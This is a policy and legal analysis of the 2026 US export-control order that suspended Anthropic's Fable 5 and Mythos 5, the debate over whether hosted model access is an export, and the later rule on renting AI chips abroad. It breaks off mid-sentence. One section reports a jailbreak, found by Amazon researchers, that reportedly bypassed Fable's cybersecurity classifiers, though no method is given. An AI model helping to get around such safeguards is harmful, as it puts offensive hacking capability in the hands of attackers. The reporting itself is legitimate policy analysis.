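Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. US and British officials had helped test the safeguards before the launch. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had then approved the release.

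On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic about a security problem with Fable. The officials asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes but gave no details, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable or Mythos, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the requirement would last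 until BIS sent another letter.

The EAR's definition of a foreign person leaves out US citizens and permanent residents, so Anthropic could still lawfully serve them. But it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered tourists, foreign students and visiting engineers inside the United States. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's announcement, includes a log showing that Fable stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

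That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models, which it had been evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights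 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These duties appear in no published regulation. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes Lutnick's warning that he might reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments."

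### Two accounts of the reason

The government did not publish the letter or its evidence. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he did not explain how. Most of what is known about what prompted the order comes from officials, company sources and Anthropic. They agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the government learned of it.

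According to the government, the flaw was serious and Anthropic would not address it. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official complained to Fox Business about Anthropic's "recklessness." Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable users the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

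Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of June 12, that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak, and that recalling products over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

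On June 30, Anthropic reported that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had all found the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, a Chinese model could have given a Chinese intelligence officer everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they are weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have done with the same jailbreak. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong."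 That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards had failed badly enough to justify a worldwide ban.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery." Hostility to Anthropic is unlikely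 to be the whole explanation, because later that month the government also got OpenAI to delay a model, though by request rather than by order.

Officials may also have worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor reported US concern that Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit a rule on foreign military intelligence better than a jailbreak does. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

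### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick cited two main sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce set "interim controls" on emerging and foundational technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

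The power covers only technologies that the government has identified through a process with public comment, but the letter came three days after the models were released. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

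Section 4817 is a poor basis for the letter unless Commerce ran an identification process it has not disclosed. The government could cite BIS's 2018 request for comments, which included AI, but BIS was only asking which technologies it should identify, and it never went on to name general-purpose AI models. Commerce also withdrew its "interim" control without proposing the regulation that such a control is meant to precede.

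### A rule about military intelligence

The other authority was section 744.22 of the EAR, an end-use and end-user control. It requires licenses for exports that would help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) allows is-informed letters when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach such a service or support its work.

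This is a better basis than section 4817 because it covers any item subject to the EAR, including those not on the control list, and requires no public process. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some support to the finding of risk. It objects to the scope, calling it "without precedent" to use a risk from particular countries to require a license for every foreign person. BIS's earlier is-informed letters on chips had usually concerned particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

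The best argument for the wide scope rests on the word "diversion." A Chinese officer could open an account from Canada under a false name and Anthropic could not tell, so every foreign account carries some risk.

But the same officer could pretend to be an American, and the order left Americans' access lawful. Under this argument, BIS could also turn a rule about a few countries' spies into a worldwide license requirement for almost any popular online service. An order limited to the listed countries would have been much easier to defend, but it might have changed little because Anthropic already prohibited use from within China.

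### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Even a valid license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a software developer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, the model runs in a US data center and sends back a written answer, but its weights never leave the server. If the developer asks the same question while visiting Boston, nothing needs to cross the border. The government would then have to show a deemed export, which requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

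Whether there is a release depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible objects:

| Object of control | Foreign persons affected | How well the EAR fit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who work with the weights, and anyone who receives a copy | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular outputs | Users who receive, for example, working attack code | Arguably, if the output is technology for a controlled item |
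| Any access to the running model | Every user, whatever they ask | Poorly, unless using a model counts as receiving it |

A control on weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, who, Rozenshtein points out, might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's first letter covered the foreign employees, but his second exempted them.

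### Outputs as controlled technology

The argument about outputs starts from the definition of "technology," which covers information necessary to develop or use items under the EAR. Rozenshtein gives the example of equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote instructions for using such software and sent them to a foreign user, the instructions themselves might be controlled technology. They would clearly have been released, because the user would have received them in full.

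This could justify a license requirement for some answers, but most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Lutnick named the models but no particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled items that those outputs might help someone develop. A user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and BIS has written that potential access is not a release.

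The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among its examples. Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, well before large language models existed.

Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. It would say that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, so the government had to block all foreign use. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which is disputed. The argument also raises a question of proportion, because the order stopped someone in Toronto from checking harmless code in order to prevent someone else from obtaining an attack tool.

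### Access as a way of copying the model

The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will also argue that access to a model is equivalent to release, because of the risk of *distillation*. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability without the new model's developer seeing the original's weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

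The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, though the process is slow and difficult. Yet sharing object code does not count as a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make that sharing a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

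The comparison is good but not perfect, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering a large program, and what a rival obtains may be more dangerous. Distillation takes many queries, so the argument best supports a limit on bulk use. It does not explain why a single question from Toronto should need a license. The Diffusion Rule had addressed distillation through the way it counted training computation, and did not treat a model's outputs as a copy of its weights.

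### Cloud computing as a service

The strongest evidence against treating access as an export is BIS's own advisory opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting people use software over the internet, without transferring technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

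A 2016 BIS rule is consistent with them. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because the inspection must reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees even less, since the user gets only text, which does not reveal the model's weights, source code or design.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. This is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. BIS could also change its interpretation. But an agency that abandons a position companies have relied on for 17 years would normally explain why, and Lutnick did not do so in the letter.

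The essay also suggests that Anthropic could argue that Fable is published software, and so outside the EAR, because hundreds of millions of people could use it. This defense looks less promising, because those people could use Fable only as a service and none received a copy that they could pass on. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to argue both that its users receive none of the model and that it has published the model to them.

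Control list entry 4E091 would not have solved the government's problem either, because it covered only model weights. The essay wrongly treats the entry as already removed.

IEEPA's broader powers might have fitted better, and the Treasury already uses them to prohibit some cloud services to Russia. But they require a suitable declared emergency, and the one the essay considers, declared in 2019 over communications technology, mainly concerns foreign products coming into the United States. ECRA carries over IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, so Anthropic could have raised it against an order under either law. The essay wrongly counts the exemption as a drawback of IEEPA that the EAR do not share.

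The government had a good case for controlling foreign nationals' access to the weights and a possible case for controlling some outputs. Its case for requiring a license for every prompt from every foreign national was weak, and weakest for those already in the United States, where it would have to rely on the deemed export rule.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued instead. Legion is American and could lawfully have kept using Fable, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Its product also depended on Anthropic's models, so it could claim a direct financial injury from the shutdown.

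Legion sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials that the government could not control. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential," because competitors would move ahead while it waited. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case.

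Eight days later, Anthropic began restoring access, and Legion then dropped the suit. An injunction would no longer have had any effect. Legion could have argued that the case was not moot because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, and courts sometimes hear cases against a government that reverses a policy after being sued. But that would have meant a long dispute over an order that no longer affected the company.

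So no judge ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A later plaintiff would also have to overcome ECRA's limits on court review.

### GPT-5.6 and the absence of a general rule

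While Anthropic's models were offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. An unnamed source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

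OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 it gave the model to about 20 partners, each of which the government had approved by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government had cleared the model for wide release by July 8. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default."

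News accounts describe the limits on GPT-5.6 as a government request, not a license requirement. The limits were part of a voluntary process that President Trump had set up in an executive order on June 2, a week before Fable's release. Developers may offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order disclaimed any "licensing regime." Still, OpenAI could hardly ignore a request from a department that had just shut down a competitor's product. Commerce withdrew the Anthropic letter within three weeks, so the letter probably had more influence as an example than through any license application.

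Unlike a letter, a voluntary process lets officials examine a model before the public depends on it and gives the developer time to fix problems. But OpenAI's partners had no published standard to meet, and the list of partners was secret. Neither process can do much about a Chinese model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, even if Americans use it, because export controls restrict only what leaves the country.

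Mayer Brown suggested a more regular method, in which BIS would write a technical description of the models that concern it and place them under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control but has not yet classified elsewhere. Every developer could then check its own models against the same description.

BIS has published no rule that applies the June letter's theory to AI models in general, so a developer cannot look up whether its next model will need a license before foreigners may use it. The only general rule on remote access that BIS has issued since then is its November 2026 rule, which it describes as covering advanced chips and servers.

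## The rule on renting AI chips abroad, November 2026

From late 2023, a Chinese company could not buy H100s for a data center in China, or for one it owned in Malaysia, without a license that BIS would presume to deny. It could still rent them, because if a Malaysian company bought the chips and a laboratory in Beijing used them over the internet, nobody had exported anything to a Chinese buyer. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to BIS's 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, under which supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

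Renting has since become a large part of China's supply of computing power. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of that rental demand comes from Southeast Asia.

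For the US government, renting out chips is safer than selling them in one respect, because the operator can cut off a customer's access. But once a customer has trained a model, it can copy the weights to its own computers, and cutting off access after that won't stop it from using the model.

### Earlier attempts

BIS first tried to regulate the renting of chips through cloud companies. In January 2024 it proposed a rule under IEEPA, relying on an emergency declared over foreign hacking. The rule would have required American providers of cloud infrastructure, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty on his first day back in office.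 The proposal was mainly a way to find out who was renting, and it would not have applied to a Malaysian operator selling time on its own machines.

In May 2025, when BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on training models for Chinese companies. The guidance warned that sellers might need a license if they knew that a data center would use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered chips already installed. But the guidance relied on existing end-use controls, so a Chinese laboratory training an ordinary chatbot could still rent chips abroad.

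The January 2026 rule on H200 sales required BIS's licensees in China to screen their remote customers, but it covered remote access only to the chips it licensed. By August officials were considering broader limits, according to Wang (2026), *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. The rule on renting chips abroad appeared on November 16, a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The resignation heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Since officials had been working on the problem for months, the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

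### The end-use control

The core of the rule is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips anywhere in the world if the person doing so knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also applies if only a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

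The control covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology. It does not apply to the H20, which is too slow for 3A090. Morrison Foerster points out that exporters cannot use the *de minimis* rule here. A covered US-origin chip stays under the control even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The control depends on where a company is headquartered, not where its staff work. An American bank's office in Shanghai can use rented chips in Malaysia without triggering it, but a Chinese company's office in London would trigger it by using them above the threshold. The control also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller if the chip seller knows about the arrangement. A startup that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, with no Chinese parent, is harder to classify. Its headquarters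 are outside China, but BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control from China.

Case-by-case review makes the rule less strict than it first appears. A Chinese company faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy Nvidia's B200s for its own data center in Malaysia, but not if it wants to rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator. On paper, renting is therefore still the easier way to get the best chips.

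### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A volume of computing is significant if it exceeds 12 million in aggregate TPP. For the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so 757 chips stay under it and 758 exceed it. For the B200, at about 36,000 each, the limit is 333 chips, or fewer than five of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells that generation.

A laboratory can still do useful work with 757 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million hours of computing on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed for AI. On 757 H100s that would take

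2,790,000 ÷ 757 = 3,686 hours,

or about five months. A frontier model is another matter. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 757 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old control on model weights. The cap therefore leaves room for experiments, for adapting existing models and for serving a modest number of users, but not for competing at the frontier from a single rented site.

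The threshold applies to the computing that a data center operator supplies to Chinese companies, so an operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese customer without a license under section 744.24. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center, but that is true only when it is compared with the data center's total size.

The threshold applies across "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so operators cannot avoid it just by dividing a large order among several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model on them, since the chips must constantly exchange data during training, but it could run a copy of a finished model at each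 site. The threshold is therefore better suited to limiting training than inference, although BIS wants to restrict both.

BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies." The difference matters to an operator with ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s. Each customer uses about 1.6 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million, which is over the limit, so a cautious operator will count them together.

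### Shopping recommendations and existing customers

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is important to companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and rents many AI chips in Southeast Asia.

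The rule will be hard to police. A chip that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and the operator of a data center often cannot see what a customer is running. BIS could ask for contracts, audits or usage records, but a customer that wants to cheat only needs to change its software.

BIS gave a 90-day grace period, starting November 19, to data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule came out. To continue, they must have a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." The grace period for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect ends sooner, on December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

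### Five countries and the power to add more

Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires a license for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data center has Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt only from the country-based license requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license if its new chips will supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the exemption depends on monthly reports.

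Some hypothetical cases show how the two requirements fit together:

| Case | License needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| New H100s for an American-owned center in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, if the monthly reports are filed |
| New H100s for a Japanese-owned center in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| New H100s for a center in Japan that will rent 500 of them to a Chinese company | No, because 500 are below the threshold |
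| New H100s for a center in Japan that will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the end use |
| H100s in Texas, bought from a US warehouse and rented to a Chinese company | No, because nobody exports the chips |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries, because a Malaysian competitor, for example, must wait for a license to buy the same chips for the same local customers. BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that American companies are easier to inspect and punish, but a Malaysian firm that has never served a Chinese customer will see it as protection for its American rivals.

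BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion. It said it might restrict imports from their countries, require more licenses for chips, or lower their standing in the export control system. It could also add the people and companies involved to the Entity List. These threats are not limited to the five countries, because the end-use control applies everywhere.

### A condition on the chip

BIS attached a condition to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chip, and remote use by a Chinese company is the end use that triggers the condition. This is narrower than treating remote access to powerful chips as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule greatly narrows what BIS's old cloud opinions allowed but does not entirely overturn them.

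This choice explains the Texas case. A chip that stays in the United States never goes through an export, reexport or in-country transfer, so the condition doesn't apply to it. The rule is therefore aimed at computing in Johor but doesn't cover the same computing in Dallas. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

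BIS has fairly strong statutory authority over new chips sent abroad. ECRA lets it control shipments of items and consider their end use. BIS can also control chips made in Taiwan, because it kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

It is less clear that ECRA covers a data center that bought its chips years ago and now takes on a Chinese customer. BIS says the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. But the chips stay in the same racks and belong to the same company, so to call this an in-country transfer, the government has to show that the end use or end user has changed.

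A customer who rents computing time does not fit the term "end user" well, because the EAR use it for a person who both receives and uses the item, and the customer receives only the results. The stronger argument is that the end use has changed. Suppose the chips once detected fraud for a bank in Kuala Lumpur and now train a model for a laboratory in Beijing. The operator could answer that its own use of the chips, selling computing, is the same as before.

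Both descriptions are accurate, and ECRA does not settle how specific an end use has to be. The government probably has the better case when a customer takes a large block of chips for training, because an owner could otherwise escape almost any end-use control by calling the use "cloud computing." The operator's best evidence is the opinions in which BIS, for 17 years, treated computing capacity as a service outside the regulations.

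Even this argument is hard to make about an existing Chinese customer, because neither the end use nor the end user changed on November 19. That weakness may explain why the 90-day provision threatens "future export restrictions." BIS can refuse an operator its next shipment of chips without proving that continuing an old contract is a transfer. The risk of losing those shipments may be enough to make a company that depends on Nvidia's newest products comply. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable," and companies that relied on the old opinions have good reason to challenge them.

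### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would avoid most of these difficulties by amending the statute to add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control. Remote access here means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The government would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of end use before it could regulate. It could write rules covering existing customers and Chinese companies that use chips in Texas.

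An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but did not pass the Senate. The House passed the present bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues still listed it among legislation "on the way."

The November rule weakens the argument that BIS can do nothing about renting without the bill, but it strengthens the argument for putting BIS's authority in a statute. BIS can suspend its own rule with a notice in the Federal Register, as it did with the Affiliates Rule, and operators can challenge the parts with weak support in ECRA. A statute would settle that BIS has the power to regulate renting, although BIS would still decide how to use it.

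### Supporters, lenders and tenants

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" and said that China had exploited such loopholes for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," the fellow said, according to Stan.

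Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, objects to treating the old arrangement as a scandal. Commenting on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of the Malaysian data centers that serve China's leading AI companies, he argues that the US government chose this system for good reasons. He is right that the basic arrangement was lawful, and BIS had known about it since at least 2023, when it asked the public how to address it. The rule is therefore a change of policy, and operators who signed contracts under the old one can fairly complain about the 90 days. But the arrangement's legality and BIS's knowledge of it are weak reasons to leave the gap open.

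Suppliers reacted at once. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

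AIAIAI.FYI credits SemiAnalysis with tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. In SemiAnalysis's own post, Nanos and colleagues give a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026. They draw it from public trade statistics, many of which record direct imports into China, so it does not confirm the $12.58 billion. Neither number measures permanent losses, since a delayed project may go ahead with a license or with different tenants.

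Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. In Malaysia and Thailand, the China-linked share is above 45 percent. Bridge and DayOne, two operators with close ties to ByteDance, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and US private equity firms own four of the ten. The rule may also have effects outside Southeast Asia, because deals in Japan are already under review and ByteDance's data centers in Finland could come under the end-use control.

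Southeast Asian banks are also exposed, having supplied 31 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that data centers in the region have raised since 2023. European banks supplied 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. Garcia Herrero identifies only $3.6 billion of lending to projects that earn more than 80 percent of their revenue from Chinese sources, but warns that this figure is low because data is scarce. If American cloud companies take the space that Chinese tenants leave, the lenders may lose little. Otherwise, Malaysia and its neighbors will have too few customers for the buildings and power lines.

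China would mainly lose training capacity. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese AI chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100, and their makers compete with phone and car companies for SMIC's limited production. Beijing could also retaliate strongly through rare earths. She expects the rule's fate to depend on talks before the trade truce expires on January 10. The truce ends nine days before comments on the rule close and more than five weeks before existing services need their licenses, so operators have to decide whether to keep their Chinese tenants while the terms could still change.

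## What the controls have done so far

The United States has restricted AI chip exports for more than four years. How well the controls have worked depends on their purpose, and officials and supporters have given at least three.

### Three aims

BIS justified the October 2022 rule mostly by citing weapons and military planning. Jake Sullivan wanted as large a technological lead as possible. Supporters of the 2026 chip sales want American firms to keep their Chinese customers. After BIS opened the way to H200 sales, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) asked how to measure the controls' success and whether the latest changes still fit the stated objectives.

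Hardly any public evidence shows whether the controls have delayed or worsened the AI that China's military gets for weapons, intelligence and simulation. The available estimates cover commercial chips and models, and civilian companies would feel a shortage long before the armed forces did, because the government can give the military priority. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes critics who complain of economic costs "without clearly defined or measurable security gains," which is a fair complaint if the aim is to slow China's military.

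If the aim of the controls is a lead in AI, success means a wide or growing gap in computing power and in the models built with it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as one half of a strategy whose other half is building more at home and with partners. This makes the controls harder to judge, because a construction boom in Texas would widen the gap even if BIS did nothing.

If the aim is to keep the market, success means that American firms earn revenue and Chinese developers keep using American technology. This aim can conflict with preserving the US lead in AI. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also give Chinese models a platform for spreading.

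### How much computing power China has

Researchers estimate how many AI chips each company made or sold, because nobody has a census. They convert those estimates into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s and sometimes check the result against satellite pictures of data centers.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, estimates that the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be six to seven times what is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, if controls do not tighten much. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026, also gives a ratio of about seven. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which explains the assumptions behind a forecast of AI development, uses a ratio of five and gives China 15 percent of the world's computing power.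 With a ratio of seven, China's share would be 12.5 percent if the two countries owned every chip in the world, and it is a little lower because other countries own some. A fair reading of these estimates is that China's share is between 10 and 15 percent.

A share can hold steady while the amount behind it grows very fast. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That rate allows a rough conversion of the gap into time. If American capacity grows as fast as the world's, then the United States had as much as China has now

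ln 7 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.6 years ago,

or about 20 months. Doubling the ratio to 14 would add only seven months to the delay.

The gap in computing power is wider between single sites than between national totals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the AI equipment at Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia could draw up to 286 megawatts. They put the campus's computing power at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The campus lags because its chips do less computing per watt, not because China is short of electricity.

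### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and SMIC makes them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, another Epoch AI study, estimated Huawei's output for 2026 by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of its flagship chip:

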